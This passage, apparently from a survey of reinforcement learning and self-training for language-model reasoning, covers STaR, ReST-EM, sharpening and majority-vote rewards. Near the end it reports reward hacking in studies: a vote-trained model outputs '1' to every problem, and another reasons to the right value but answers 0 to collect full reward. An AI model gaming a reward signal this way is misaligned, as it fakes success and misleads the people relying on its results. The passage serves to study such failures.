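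*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) counts a problem as solvable if at least one of 256 attempts succeeds. During ordinary reward training, some unsolved problems became solvable, but a growing number of others stopped being solvable. The total can therefore fall even when the model has made real gains on some problems. Some of these changes are probably due to chance, because a model that solves a problem on average once in 1,000 attempts will fail 256 times in a row 77 per cent of the time. A second set of 256 attempts by the untrained model would also have solved a few of the problems it failed to solve the first time.

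Another experiment in the same paper is less open to this objection. It restricts the updates to problems with a particular number of successes in eight attempts. With updates only from problems that had no successes, pass@256 on the whole benchmark rose above the base model's, on both benchmarks tested. Updates from problems with more successes could lower it. (Plain GRPO makes no update from eight failures, so the signal must come from later successes or from a penalty on the failed answers.)

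### Combining known skills

A model might also gain an ability by combining skills it already has. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* that reward training produces new skills this way. Their experiments use an artificial task in which a model that can already apply two functions separately has to apply one to the result of the other.

*Composition-RL* (2026) applies a similar idea to ordinary mathematics problems, joining two so that the second needs the answer to the first. Models trained on these pairs were then tested on chains of three. A 4-billion-parameter model averaged 69.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 40.3 per cent after reward training on the original problems. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the figures were 78.4 and 58.5 per cent. These gains are large, but even the smaller model solved about 40 per cent of the chains without training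 on pairs, so they were not out of its reach.

Other experiments suggest that models learn to combine skills mainly when training rewards them for doing so. For *OMEGA* (2025), researchers trained models on separate mathematical skills, without any examples that needed two at once. The models often exceeded 69 per cent accuracy on the separate skills but almost always failed on problems that combined them. On problems that needed a new kind of strategy, accuracy mostly stayed near zero. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports the same pattern for inserting and deleting items. Practice on single operations gave little or no gain on sequences that mixed the two, while practice on mixed sequences improved both.

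Rewarding a model for combining skills may not be enough if it never combines them. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models solved chains of algebra sub-problems. After fine-tuning on two-part worked examples, reward training improved performance on chains of three to five parts. Without those examples, reward training brought no improvement, even though the model could solve each part. *Select and Improve* acknowledges that this conflicts with the findings of Yuan and colleagues. Sparse reward probably explains the difference.

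A model still needs the separate skills before reward training on combined tasks. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) compares fine-tuning on examples of the separate skills with fine-tuning on the same number of examples of the combined task, each followed by reward training on combined tasks. Fine-tuning on the separate skills led to better results at every data size.

Even successful transfer can be uneven. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, represented solutions to Countdown puzzles as trees of smaller calculations. Reward training carried over to puzzles with more numbers and to unseen tree shapes. But the model learned shallow, balanced trees before deep, lopsided ones, and some lopsided shapes remained difficult.

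### What short runs changed

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, collected 29 school word problems that a 1.5-billion-weight model got wrong when it always chose its most likely token, but got right after reward training. They then sampled 64 answers to each problem from the model as it was before reward training, and every problem had at least one correct answer. These problems were not very hard for the model, since 23.5 per cent of single attempts succeeded, so the result provides little evidence about harder ones.

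Some of the measured gain came from formatting. Du and colleagues rewarded a correct answer only if it appeared inside a required wrapper, and they scored answers both with and without that requirement. In a run of 2,000 further steps, accuracy rose from 0.050 to 0.408 with the requirement and from 0.300 to 0.408 without it. They interpret the second rise as a modest gain in reasoning, but the paper is inconsistent about whether the 0.300 belongs to the base model or to a partly trained one. Error ranges elsewhere in the paper imply a test of 120 problems, so the second rise would be from 36 to 49 correct answers, which is suggestive but small enough that the experiment needs repeating.

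In the same paper, putting a few worked examples in the prompt raised the base model's accuracy on GSM8K from 39.6 to 74.8 per cent, almost the 76.0 per cent it reached through reward training. On MATH-500, the examples raised accuracy from 36.0 to 45.2 per cent, while reward training raised it to 61.4 per cent. Prompting therefore reproduced nearly all of the gain from reward training on the school problems in GSM8K, but only about a third of it on the competition problems in MATH-500.

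Verma's own run is the kind of result often cited for the sharpening view, which holds that training only makes existing answers more reliable. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model gained 2.1 points at pass@1, while its pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633, or from 20 to 19 of the 30 test problems. A difference of one problem is not evidence of a real loss. The trained model's failure to solve any of the ten problems the base model had failed is more informative, and it led Verma to cancel a longer run. He calls the result decisive only for his own setup.

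### Borrowing the trained model's choices

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, changed how the base model generates its answers to see how much of the gain from reward training they could reproduce. They used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025.

| How the answers were written | pass@1 (%) | pass@16 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0 | 30.0 |
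| Power sampling at selected positions | 9.8 | 24.2 |
| Base model, with "Wait" inserted by a fixed rule | 4.5 | 20.8 |
| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.2 | 35.0 |
| Base model, with the trained model's token wherever their first choices differ | 18.4 | 43.3 |
| Reward-trained model | 19.3 | 40.0 |

Power sampling draws whole answers from the base model in proportion to their probability raised to a power, here the fourth, so an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. On MATH-500 this recovered 18 to 27 per cent of the gain from reward training across three models, but on the AIME it brought no consistent benefit. Reward training therefore does more than make likely answers likelier, because it favours correct answers whether or not they were the most likely.

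The most successful intervention ran both models side by side and compared their preferred next tokens at each step. When these differed, the program used the trained model's choice. Otherwise, it sampled from the base model. The trained model supplied about 4 per cent of the tokens, yet the hybrid recovered 90.5 per cent of the gain. Answers averaged 6,217 tokens, so 4 per cent is about 250 replacements per answer, more than the phrase "a few decisions" in the paper's subtitle implies.

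The trained model began its answers with "Alright", and forcing the base model to do the same recovered 35 per cent of the gain. The later replacements added another 5.2 points of accuracy. Most of the replacements Zhang and colleagues examined were ordinary changes of wording, and few were words such as "Wait". Inserting "Wait" by rule did harm, so its value depends on where it appears. Verma found a similar concentration when he scored 2,048 tokens of mathematical text under his base and trained models. Half of the change fell on the 5 per cent of tokens where the base model had been least certain.

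These results suggest that the base model can carry out most of a solution if something else makes the choices at certain points. Those choices still matter, because accuracy reached only 14.7 per cent when the program used the base model's own first choice at the same points, after the same opening word. Zhang and colleagues also caution that their findings don't establish whether training created solutions the base model could not have written.

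### The loss of variety

Reward training usually makes a model's answers more alike. Zhang and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each problem and found an average of 15.6 different openings from the base model and 3.2 from the trained one. Both models solved about 61 per cent of the problems when given 256 attempts at each (pass@256). The hybrid, which kept 9.7 different openings, solved 67.5 per cent. Its lead over the trained model was statistically significant, but its lead over the base model was not. The trained model's choices were therefore more useful than its own pass@256 suggested.

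Sampling more randomly from a trained model does not restore what training removed. Yue and colleagues made sampling more random until the trained model's output was as varied as the base model's, but it still fell behind at large k.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) reports that training helps on problems where the correct answer is already the model's most common one, but can do harm where the correct answer appears only occasionally. Repeated attempts and a verifier are most useful on the second kind of problem, so a model that can no longer solve them is less suitable for search even if its accuracy improves. The evidence covers one model family and two mathematics benchmarks.

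### Three claims in one dispute

A language model gives every token some probability, so its support, the set of answers with a probability above zero, contains every possible text. The strongest claim, that reward training cannot reach anything outside the base model's support, is therefore true but rules nothing out. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would produce a correct solution given an astronomical number of attempts. Their tests did exclude the least likely tokens at each step, but that limit came from the sampling settings rather than the model.

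Training can sometimes bring problems within reach that were practically out of reach before. Practice on shorter problems can make much longer ones solvable, as in the earlier example of 80-step problems, even though no single step is new. Reward training has also produced superhuman play in board games. For language models, the experiments on combined skills and on previously unsolved problems also support this, but the clearest of them use artificial tasks, and success depends on a suitable starting point.

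There is good evidence that short runs of reward training mostly sharpen existing abilities in mathematics, based on runs of a few hundred steps on models with up to 32 billion weights. Sharpening may not explain the whole gain, because neither prompting nor power sampling fully reproduced it on hard problems. The finding also may not hold for longer runs or other kinds of tasks. To settle the question for a particular model, developers would need pass@k curves from before and after training, a count of the problems gained and lost, and a second sample from the base model to measure how many of those changes are due to chance.

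## Training a model on its own checked answers

Fine-tuning requires worked solutions, which are expensive to write, and many datasets contain only questions and final answers. A developer can instead sample solutions from the model itself and discard those that fail an external check, such as an answer key or a set of tests. The developer then fine-tunes the model on the rest and repeats the process with the improved model. Apart from the check, this needs only ordinary fine-tuning, and researchers were using it on language models almost three years before DeepSeek released R1.

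### Self-training in classification

The loop is older than language models. In 1995 the computational linguist David Yarowsky published a program that works out which meaning an ambiguous word has in a text. For "plant", he started with the few occurrences that had a telltale word nearby, such as "life" for the living kind and "manufacturing" for the factory. The program learned from these which other words indicated each meaning. It then labelled the occurrences it was most confident about and learned from the larger set. To limit errors, it removed a label if its confidence in that label later fell below a threshold. Because a word rarely changes meaning within a document, the program could also use the clear cases in a document to correct a doubtful one.

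Dong-Hyun Lee applied the idea to neural networks in 2013 under the name pseudo-labels. He trained a network to read handwritten digits using 100 to 3,000 labelled pictures, and for every other picture the network used its own most probable answer as the label. Many of these labels were wrong at first, so Lee gave them almost no weight early in training and increased it gradually.

Noisy Student (2019), by Qizhe Xie and colleagues at Google, trained a network on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and used it to label 300 million more. A second network of the same size or larger learned from both sets and became the labeller for the next round. Noisy Student dropped photographs with low-confidence labels and evened out the number in each class. It also distorted the second network's pictures and randomly disabled parts of that network during training, so that the network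 had to learn something more robust than the first one's answers.

All three methods use the model's own confidence to judge a label, so they don't catch mistakes the model is confident about. When a mathematics problem has a known answer, the model's answer can be checked against it instead.

### STaR, line by line

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, used such a check to train a language model on its own rationales, meaning the reasoning it writes before an answer. They started with a large set of questions and answers, plus about ten worked examples for the prompt. Their algorithm has eight lines:

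1. Copy the original model. The copy writes the first round's rationales.
2. Begin a round with the model from the previous one.
3. Have this model write a rationale and an answer for every question.
4. Have it do the same again with the correct answer marked in the prompt.
5. Keep the rationales from line 3 that end in the correct answer.
6. For questions the model got wrong in line 3, keep the rationales from line 4 that end in the correct answer.
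7. Fine-tune the original model on everything kept in lines 5 and 6.
8. Return to line 2, and stop when accuracy levels off.

To avoid overfitting, Zelikman and colleagues train the original model in line 7 rather than the latest one. Only the written solutions carry over between rounds, so a bad round can harm later ones only through the solutions it produces.

Without lines 4 and 6, the model learns nothing from questions it fails, so it stops improving once it stops solving new ones. Zelikman and colleagues call their remedy rationalization. For the question "Where do you put your grapes just before checking out?", the prompt marks "grocery cart" as correct, and the model only has to justify that answer. The training example leaves out the mark, as if the model had found the answer unaided.

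The experiments used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. The table shows percentage accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five options each, and on GSM8K, a set of school word problems.

| Method | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt, no training | 36.6 | 3.1 |
| Fine-tuning on final answers only | 60.0 | 5.8 |
| STaR without rationalization | 68.8 | 10.1 |
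| STaR with rationalization | 72.5 | 10.7 |

On CommonsenseQA, STaR came close to matching a GPT-3 model about 30 times larger, which had been trained to give answers directly and scored 73.0 per cent. Zelikman and colleagues report the best round's accuracy on the development set, which probably overstates STaR's performance a little. Checking answers helps little when the model can't write a derivation that reaches the correct one, and on GSM8K the final model had learned from only 28.7 per cent of the training questions. Rationalization supplied just 0.5 percentage points of that share.

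Rationalization helped more on addition problems with written steps. After one round with it, accuracy on two-digit sums rose from below 1 per cent to 32 per cent. Without it, the model generally made little progress on sums of a given length until it did well on sums one digit shorter, which resembles the implicit curriculum in reward training. The loop also requires a model with some initial ability. GPT-2, an older and smaller model, could not start improving this way even on arithmetic.

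### What the loop optimizes

*Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes et al., 2023) derives a similar loop from expectation-maximization, a standard statistical method for problems in which part of the data is hidden. Here the hidden part is a good solution to each question. The method, ReST-EM, samples many solutions per question and omits rationalization.

Let p(o) be the probability that the model writes solution o, and P the total probability of all correct solutions. For any distribution q that contains only correct solutions,

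log P ≥ −KL(q ‖ p)

where KL is the divergence between the two distributions. The expectation step chooses the q that makes the two sides equal. This is the model's own distribution without the wrong solutions, rescaled to add up to 1:

q(o) = p(o)/P if o is correct, and 0 otherwise

The program does not need to calculate q, because sampling from the model and discarding the failures, which is called rejection sampling, produces samples from q. The maximization step holds q fixed and adjusts the weights to bring p closer to q, which amounts to fine-tuning on the kept samples. This raises the right-hand side, and log P must be at least as high.

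Suppose the model writes one correct solution with probability 0.15, another with probability 0.05, and wrong ones the rest of the time. Then P is 0.20, and q assigns the two correct solutions probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. Fine-tuning makes both more likely and is meant to keep their ratio at three to one. The guarantee covers only the training questions and assumes enough samples and successful fine-tuning.

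The loop is closely related to the policy gradient. If rewards are 0 or 1, wrong answers contribute nothing to that gradient, leaving only the fine-tuning gradient for the correct ones. The first gradient step on all the correct samples is therefore a REINFORCE step without a baseline. After that step the methods differ, because the loop keeps training on solutions from the old model, while a policy gradient method samples new ones.

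Several other methods also train a model on its own checked answers. Rejection sampling fine-tuning does a single round of sampling, filtering and training. RAFT keeps the highest-scoring sample for each prompt, so it can also use graded rewards. In expert iteration, which Anthony, Tian and Barber introduced in 2017, a slow "expert" finds better answers than the network would give, and the network learns to imitate them. Their expert for board games was a tree search. For language models, repeated sampling and a filter can replace the tree search.

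### Which problems get into the training set

A question contributes to training only if at least one attempt succeeds. If the model solves a question with probability 0.05 per attempt, sixteen attempts all fail with probability 0.95^16 = 0.44, so the question enters the training set with probability 0.56. More attempts raise this probability, but they produce far more solutions to easy questions than to hard ones.

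| Pass rate | Chance of entering after 16 attempts | Chance after 32 attempts | Correct solutions expected from 32 attempts | Expected number kept with a limit of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 15% | 27% | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.05 | 56% | 81% | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 0.25 | 99% | over 99% | 8.0 | 7.7 |
| 0.90 | over 99% | over 99% | 28.8 | 10.0 |

Without a limit on the correct solutions kept per question, a question with a pass rate of 0.9 supplies 18 times as many training examples as one with a pass rate of 0.05. Singh and colleagues sampled 32 solutions per mathematics question and 64 per coding question but kept at most 10, which lowers the ratio in the table to about 6. A limit of one would lower it to close to 1 but would discard most of the correct solutions.

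The limit also changes what the loop optimizes. If the loop keeps every correct solution, it weights questions as a policy gradient does, with the slope p(1 − p) from the earlier single-weight example. If it keeps the same number for every solved question, the slope is 1 − p, as it would be if each question came with a human-written solution. Hard questions then count for more, but questions the model never solved still add nothing, whatever the limit.

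### What ReST-EM achieved

Singh and colleagues tested ReST-EM on Google's PaLM 2 models, using 7,500 questions from the MATH benchmark and 2,342 introductory coding problems from APPS. On MATH, the larger model reached 41.0 per cent after two rounds and 41.9 per cent after three. A single round with three times as many solutions per question reached 40.3 per cent, so repeating the loop helped only slightly. In coding, the second round made the results worse, even though accuracy on the training problems kept rising. Singh and colleagues suspect that the model was overfitting the small set of training problems.

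Fine-tuning on the model's own solutions also gave higher accuracy than fine-tuning on human-written ones, when each set had one solution for each of the same 5,000 or so MATH questions. Singh and colleagues suggest that this is because the model's solutions are closer to what it would write anyway. However, the comparison covered only questions the model had already solved.

The fine-tuned PaLM 2 model beat its base model on pass@k at every k tested, in contrast to the crossover that Yue and colleagues found after reward training. Its lead was usually largest with a single attempt. Like STaR, ReST-EM restarts from the base model in each round. When Singh and colleagues continued training from the latest model instead, accuracy on APPS was similar, but the gains carried over less well to another coding benchmark.

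### Labelling slightly longer problems

STaR and ReST-EM need an answer for every question. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) provided answers only for short problems. A model trained on sums of up to 10 digits may get many 11-digit sums right, so their method has the model label 50,000 sums of that length. A filter removes suspicious labels, and training continues on the old and new data together. The model then labels 12-digit sums, and so on.

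Most of the experiments used a network with 14 million parameters.

| Task | Longest problems with supplied answers | Length reached | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, last digit first | 16 digits | about 100 digits | None |
| Copying or reversing a string | 10 characters | over 120 characters | None |
| Addition in normal order | 10 digits | 70 digits, at over 98% accuracy | Answer length |
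| Multiplication with written steps | 5 × 5 digits | 9 × 9 digits | Answer length and agreement of four models out of five |
| Shortest path through a maze | 9 moves | 30 moves | Agreement of three models |

Addition is easier with the last digit first, because each digit of the answer depends only on two digits and a carry. In normal order, the first digit may depend on a carry that starts at the last digit.

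These filters work without the correct answers. The length filter removes answers much shorter than the longest in their batch, because a model often drops digits or steps when a problem is unusually long. The agreement filter compares answers from models that started from different random weights and so tend to make different mistakes. When multiplying five-digit by six-digit numbers, individual models were right 31 per cent of the time on average, but answers shared by at least four of the five models were right 93.3 per cent of the time.

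Without a filter, the model failed on the harder tasks, reaching 13.7 per cent accuracy on 6 × 6 multiplication after seven rounds. Training on wrong labels at one length makes the model worse at the next, so its next labels contain more errors. Lee and colleagues call the resulting collapse an error avalanche. The model also memorized its mistakes, and its accuracy on 19-digit sums that it had mislabelled fell further in later rounds.

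However, errors do not always accumulate. The model that added in normal order was still more than 98 per cent accurate at 70 digits. If every round had passed on all earlier errors and spoiled another 1 per cent of the labels, only 55 per cent would have been right after 60 rounds. Lee and colleagues added wrong labels to test how much error a model can tolerate. Accuracy stayed steady until the share of wrong labels reached a certain level, then fell sharply, and the model tolerated a larger share after 20 rounds than after 5. Realistic mistakes, such as dropped digits, did more damage than random numbers.

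In copying and in addition with the last digit first, the model also generalized further beyond its training lengths as the rounds went on. This allowed larger increases in length between rounds, and a faster schedule for multiplication reached 10 × 10 digits in 19 rounds instead of 41. Each round made later improvement easier, as the strict definition of recursion requires, but only within a single task and under a method that people designed. For copying and addition, the faster schedule relied on test accuracy to decide which lengths were safe, and a developer without the right answers could not measure it.

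In *Compositional Self-Improvement*, Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026) split a long problem into parts the model can already solve and combine the answers, instead of having the model label the whole problem directly. From 11 + 22 = 33 and 33 + 44 = 77, their program forms 1133 + 2244 = 3377. In eight rounds, this method extended a small model from 7-digit to 23-digit addition, while direct labelling on the same schedule brought little or no progress. Direct labelling may have done worse than in the experiments of Lee and colleagues because this schedule started from a shorter range and added two digits per round.

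Combining answers can introduce new errors. Joining 11 + 22 = 33 to 60 + 45 = 105 gives 33105 for 1160 + 2245, when the right answer is 3405. A filter can remove sums that carry across the join. But in another task, finding the longest run of a repeated symbol, the filter removed every example of a run that crossed the join, and the model failed on runs that extended well past it. The accuracy of the parts also matters a great deal. In a task about finding routes through connected rooms, a starting accuracy of 79.9 per cent on single rooms led to a final average of 19.4 per cent on 2 to 13 rooms, while a starting accuracy of 99.4 per cent led to an average of 80.9 per cent.

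### Uses and results since R1

Developers now often use the loop as one stage of a longer training process. For R1, DeepSeek sampled solutions from a reward-trained version of the model, removed those that were wrong or hard to read, and used about 600,000 of the rest in the second round of fine-tuning. Shin and colleagues found that brief fine-tuning on combined answers can prepare a model for reward training on tasks where its own attempts rarely succeed.

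The loop has helped less with problems that a model rarely solves. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran three rounds of STaR-style training on Qwen3-8B, with 256 problems per round. They examined results on 22 AIME problems, each of which the original model had solved at most 5 times in 1,408 attempts. STaR and two other forms of self-training each improved the model on between 0 and 2 of these problems. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions, with the same filter and amount of data, improved it on between 8 and 11. This fits the coverage calculation, since a training problem with a pass rate of 5 in 1,408 would have about a 5 per cent chance of entering the training set after 16 attempts.

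Self-training also made some problems harder for the model. Among 1,163 problems of medium difficulty, roughly 90 to 105 went from mostly solved to mostly unsolved, compared with 8 when Xu and colleagues retested an untrained model in the same way. They had chosen problems near the borderline, so the rate on ordinary problems would be lower. Sampling too few answers can show losses where none occurred. With one answer per problem, an untrained model appeared to lose 9 of 200 problems and gain 6 between two tests, so Xu and colleagues sampled 128 answers per problem. Their training runs were small, and larger ones might further extend the range of problems a model can solve.

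The early rounds usually bring most of the gain. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026), Yu, Mou and colleagues show a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model improving from 45.3 to 50.6 per cent in three rounds, then levelling off or declining. That model trained partly on unchecked labels, but training can also be unstable when the check is reliable. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026), Chen and colleagues report that the accuracy of code models trained with REINFORCE and a pass/fail grader rose and then collapsed within the same run, sometimes to near zero.

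### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A check on the final answer accepts any solution that ends correctly, even if the model guessed. On a question with five options, a model that guesses at random is right a fifth of the time, so it has a 97 per cent chance of producing at least one "correct" solution in 16 attempts. Extra sampling therefore adds lucky guesses to the training set along with hard questions, and a limit on solutions per question gives those guesses more weight.

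Zelikman and colleagues found many such cases on CommonsenseQA. In some rationales, the model only asserted that the answer must have the property in the question and that the chosen option had it. More random sampling made the problem worse. In arithmetic, it gradually made the written steps meaningless, and the model stopped improving. Rationalization carries a similar risk, because the model can copy the marked answer even when its reasoning is wrong. Singh and colleagues left it out of ReST-EM after early tests in which it substantially increased the number of solutions with correct answers but faulty reasoning.

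Training on its own answers may also harm a model's calibration, the match between its confidence and how often it is right. *EpiCaR* (2026) notes that STaR often has this effect, which is unsurprising because the model trains only on solutions that reach a correct answer.

One remedy is to use the rejected solutions. V-STaR trains a second model, a verifier, on both right and wrong solutions and uses it to choose among new ones. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) reports that V-STaR improves test accuracy by 4 to 17 per cent on common coding and mathematics benchmarks. But if the final answer decides which solutions count as right, the verifier can learn to approve solutions that reach the right answer by luck.

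Checking the steps is a more direct remedy. Lee and colleagues compared two filters for their maze task. One checked whether every move followed an open passage, and the other checked only whether the path ended in the right place. Checking the moves worked much better, because a path can reach the goal by jumping through a wall. For written reasoning, Chen and colleagues point to ReST-MCTS*, which searches over partial solutions to estimate the value of each step and selects training data by those estimates.

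Step checks are most reliable in formal mathematics, where a proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step is valid. Ordinary written solutions have no equivalent checker, so developers usually rely on a learned model to score the steps.

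## Using the model's own judgement as the training signal

The filters in the previous section mostly relied on something outside the model, such as an answer key or a set of tests. Many questions have neither, so a developer can instead have the model grade its own answers, take a vote among them, or reward the ones the model is most confident in. This training cannot add facts the model never had, so any gain must come from better use of what the weights already contain. Two papers from December 2024 formalize how this can work.

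### The generation–verification gap

A model may recognise a good answer more reliably than it writes one. Solving a sudoku requires search, for example, whereas checking a completed grid only requires reading its rows, columns and boxes. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turn this difference into a measurable quantity. They write J(f) for the average quality of model f's answers. If a judge g scores the answers and a program drops those with low scores, f[g] stands for what remains. The generation–verification gap is

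gap(f, g) = J(f[g]) − J(f)

In self-improvement, f and g are the same model. The relative gap divides the gain on each question by the largest possible gain on that question, since a model with 99 per cent accuracy can gain at most 1 percentage point. If fine-tuning reproduces the filtered answers to within an error e, the next model improves by at least the gap minus e. The loop therefore needs answers that vary in quality, a judge that can distinguish better answers from worse ones, and accurate fine-tuning.

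Suppose a model answers half of its questions correctly, and a judge passes 95 per cent of the right answers and 5 per cent of the wrong ones. Then 47.5 per cent of all answers are right and pass, while 2.5 per cent are wrong and pass, so 95 per cent of the kept answers are correct.

| Model's accuracy | Share of kept answers that are right | Gap | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.4% | 9.4 points | 0.94 |
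| 50% | 95.0% | 45.0 points | 0.90 |
| 10% | 67.9% | 57.9 points | 0.64 |
| 1% | 16.1% | 15.1 points | 0.15 |

When the model is right a tenth of the time, only 68 per cent of the kept data is correct. The judge is as accurate as before, but wrong answers now outnumber right ones nine to one, so the small share of them that it accepts makes up more of the kept data.

Repeating the loop may not remove these errors. If the judge always gives the same verdict on the same answer, and fine-tuning reproduces the kept answers perfectly, then everything the new model writes will pass. Judging it again rejects nothing, so the gap is zero even though 32 per cent of the answers are still wrong.

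In experiments by Song and colleagues on school word problems, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds for Qwen1.5 models with 7 to 72 billion weights, and the larger models did not keep improving for longer. The models also lost variety, since pass@k rose for small k but fell for large k. Some of the early gain came from formatting, because two of the models learned in the first round to put their answers where the grading program looked for them.

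The size of the gap depends heavily on the task. On trivia questions, it stayed below 1 point for Qwen2 models of every size, presumably because a model that doesn't know a fact can't recognise it either. On four-by-four sudokus, the largest Qwen2 model solved 8.8 per cent and had a gap of 17 points. The smaller models had almost no gap, so answers that are easy to check in principle don't help a model that can't check them.

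### Sharpening

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) defines sharpening as any process that shifts a model towards answers with a higher self-reward, a score computed from the model alone. The simplest self-reward in the paper is the logarithm of the probability that the base model gives to the whole answer, which favours the answers the model is most certain of. Training on this score changes the model's weights so that it directly produces answers it could already find by sampling repeatedly and scoring the samples itself.

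Sharpening can help because a model writes one token at a time and may miss the answer it gives the highest probability. Suppose it starts with "A" with probability 0.6 and with "B" with probability 0.4. The most likely continuation has a probability of 0.3 after "A" and 0.9 after "B". Choosing the most likely token at each step leads to an answer with a probability of 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, but the best answer that starts with "B" has a probability of 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. A program can find that answer by sampling many answers and comparing their probabilities. Sharpening does this search once, during training, rather than for every question.

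A model is (ε, δ)-sharpened if, on at least a fraction 1 − ε of prompts, it gives the answer the base model rates highest with probability at least 1 − δ. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.2, it gives that answer at least 80 per cent of the time on at least 90 per cent of prompts. On any prompt where that answer's probability exceeds one half, choosing the most likely token at each step always produces it.

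The cost depends on a coverage coefficient:

C = average over prompts of 1 / (probability of the favourite answer)

If the favourite has a probability of 0.5 on half the prompts and 0.001 on the other half, C is (2 + 1,000)/2 = 501, and almost all of that comes from the prompts where the favourite is rare. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method that only samples answers and looks up their probabilities needs a number of samples at least proportional to C. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual answers can avoid this requirement, but they prove this only for models with a suitable structure.

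The definition does not require the answer a model is most certain of to be correct, so whether certainty goes with correctness has to be tested by experiment. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Phi3.5-Mini on its most probable answer out of 50 for each question. Accuracy rose by 19 per cent on the MATH benchmark, relative to the original model choosing its likeliest token at each step, but by only 2 per cent on school word problems. They chose these cases because sampling had looked promising there, and they report the best point of each run. In other cases, choosing the most probable answer from a larger sample lowered accuracy. Some models were too weak for their certainty to be a good guide to correctness. For others, the most probable answers were very short ones that left out the reasoning, since answers with fewer tokens tend to be more probable.

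### Rewarding agreement with the majority

Voting is another form of self-reward. The program samples several answers to a question, treats the most common one as correct, and gives a reward of 1 to every answer that matches it.

Take a question with two possible answers, which the model gets right with probability p. Five votes produce a right majority if three, four or five of them are right. The formula, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives for any number of independent votes, is here

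10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

At p = 0.6 this is 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.68, and at p = 0.4 it is 0.32. More votes widen the difference, to 0.85 and 0.15 with 25 votes. On the question with p = 0.4, the reward pushes the model towards the wrong answer about twice as often as towards the right one, so it strengthens wrong habits as well as right ones. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, for a single question, rewarding the most likely answer drives its probability to 1 whether or not it is correct.

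Such rewards have nevertheless worked well, at least for a time. Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL; Zuo et al., 2025) applies the vote to the test questions themselves, without their answers. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) cites TTRL's result for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 500 MATH problems, where the accuracy of a 64-answer vote rose from 66.4 to 85.2 per cent. After training, a single answer was right more often than the original model's vote had been.

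In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained the same model on three sets of problems, using votes among 32 answers per problem as the training signal. At its best, vote training roughly doubled the base model's accuracy on three held-out sets of competition problems. With two of the training sets, it matched training on the true answers. With the third, DAPO, which contains 17,398 harder problems, it reached 75 per cent of the final score achieved by training on true answers. Vote training on DAPO peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while training on true answers kept improving.

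By step 1,200, the model was answering "1" to every problem, surrounded by meaningless text. The reward had jumped just as accuracy fell, because it measured agreement between answers and identical answers always agree. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a smaller model that did the same with science questions. In its reasoning, the model reached the correct 68.4 grams for a problem about a sugar solution and the correct formula for one about a spinning wheel, but it gave 0 as the final answer to both and earned full reward.

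Shafayat and colleagues tested three remedies. The first is to stop training at the peak, which they could identify with a set of labelled problems 1 per cent the size of DAPO. The second is to take the votes from a frozen copy of the base model, so that the labels don't drift as the model trains. The last is to train only on the easiest third of the problems, chosen by how strongly the model's answers agree. This last method showed no collapse in three passes through the data and came close to training with true answers on the full set. However, the reward soon settled near 0.9, which left little to learn, and Shafayat and colleagues say that longer training could still cause collapse.

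Rewording the question is another way to make it harder for a model's answers to agree without being correct. In *Co-rewarding* (2025), vote training led to a sharp decline in accuracy for three Qwen models, while a method that also uses rephrased versions of each question kept accuracy stable.

### When wrong votes cancel out

The calculation for a two-way question considers that question alone, but a training step adds up gradients from many questions. Wilson and colleagues found that, in batches of 64 to 128 questions, less than 1 per cent of the change in the model's output on a question came from that question's own gradient, and the rest came from the other questions. One wrong label therefore does little harm unless many wrong labels push the weights in the same direction. When a batch grows from 16 to 256 questions, a push shared by all of them becomes 16 times larger, while the sum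 of unrelated pushes becomes only about 4 times larger.

To test this, Wilson and colleagues corrupted the true labels in two ways and compared each resulting update with the correct one. A cosine of 1 means the two updates point in the same direction, and 0 means they are unrelated. Flipping 20 per cent of the labels at random left the estimated cosine at about 1, but flipping the same share by a rule based on response length reduced it to 0.29. The estimated cosine for majority votes was 0.997.

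They also trained Qwen3-4B for 20 steps, once with votes and once with true answers. On the 500 MATH problems, single-answer accuracy rose by 23.7 points with votes and by 26.2 points with true answers. The accuracy of a 64-answer vote rose from 74.7 to 77.2 per cent with vote training and to 84.5 per cent with true answers. Most of the gain from vote training was therefore sharpening, meaning that the model learned to give in a single answer what it could already reach by voting. Some of the gain went beyond this, because 13 of 66 difficult problems on which the original majority was wrong had a correct majority after vote training, about three times as many as chance would produce.

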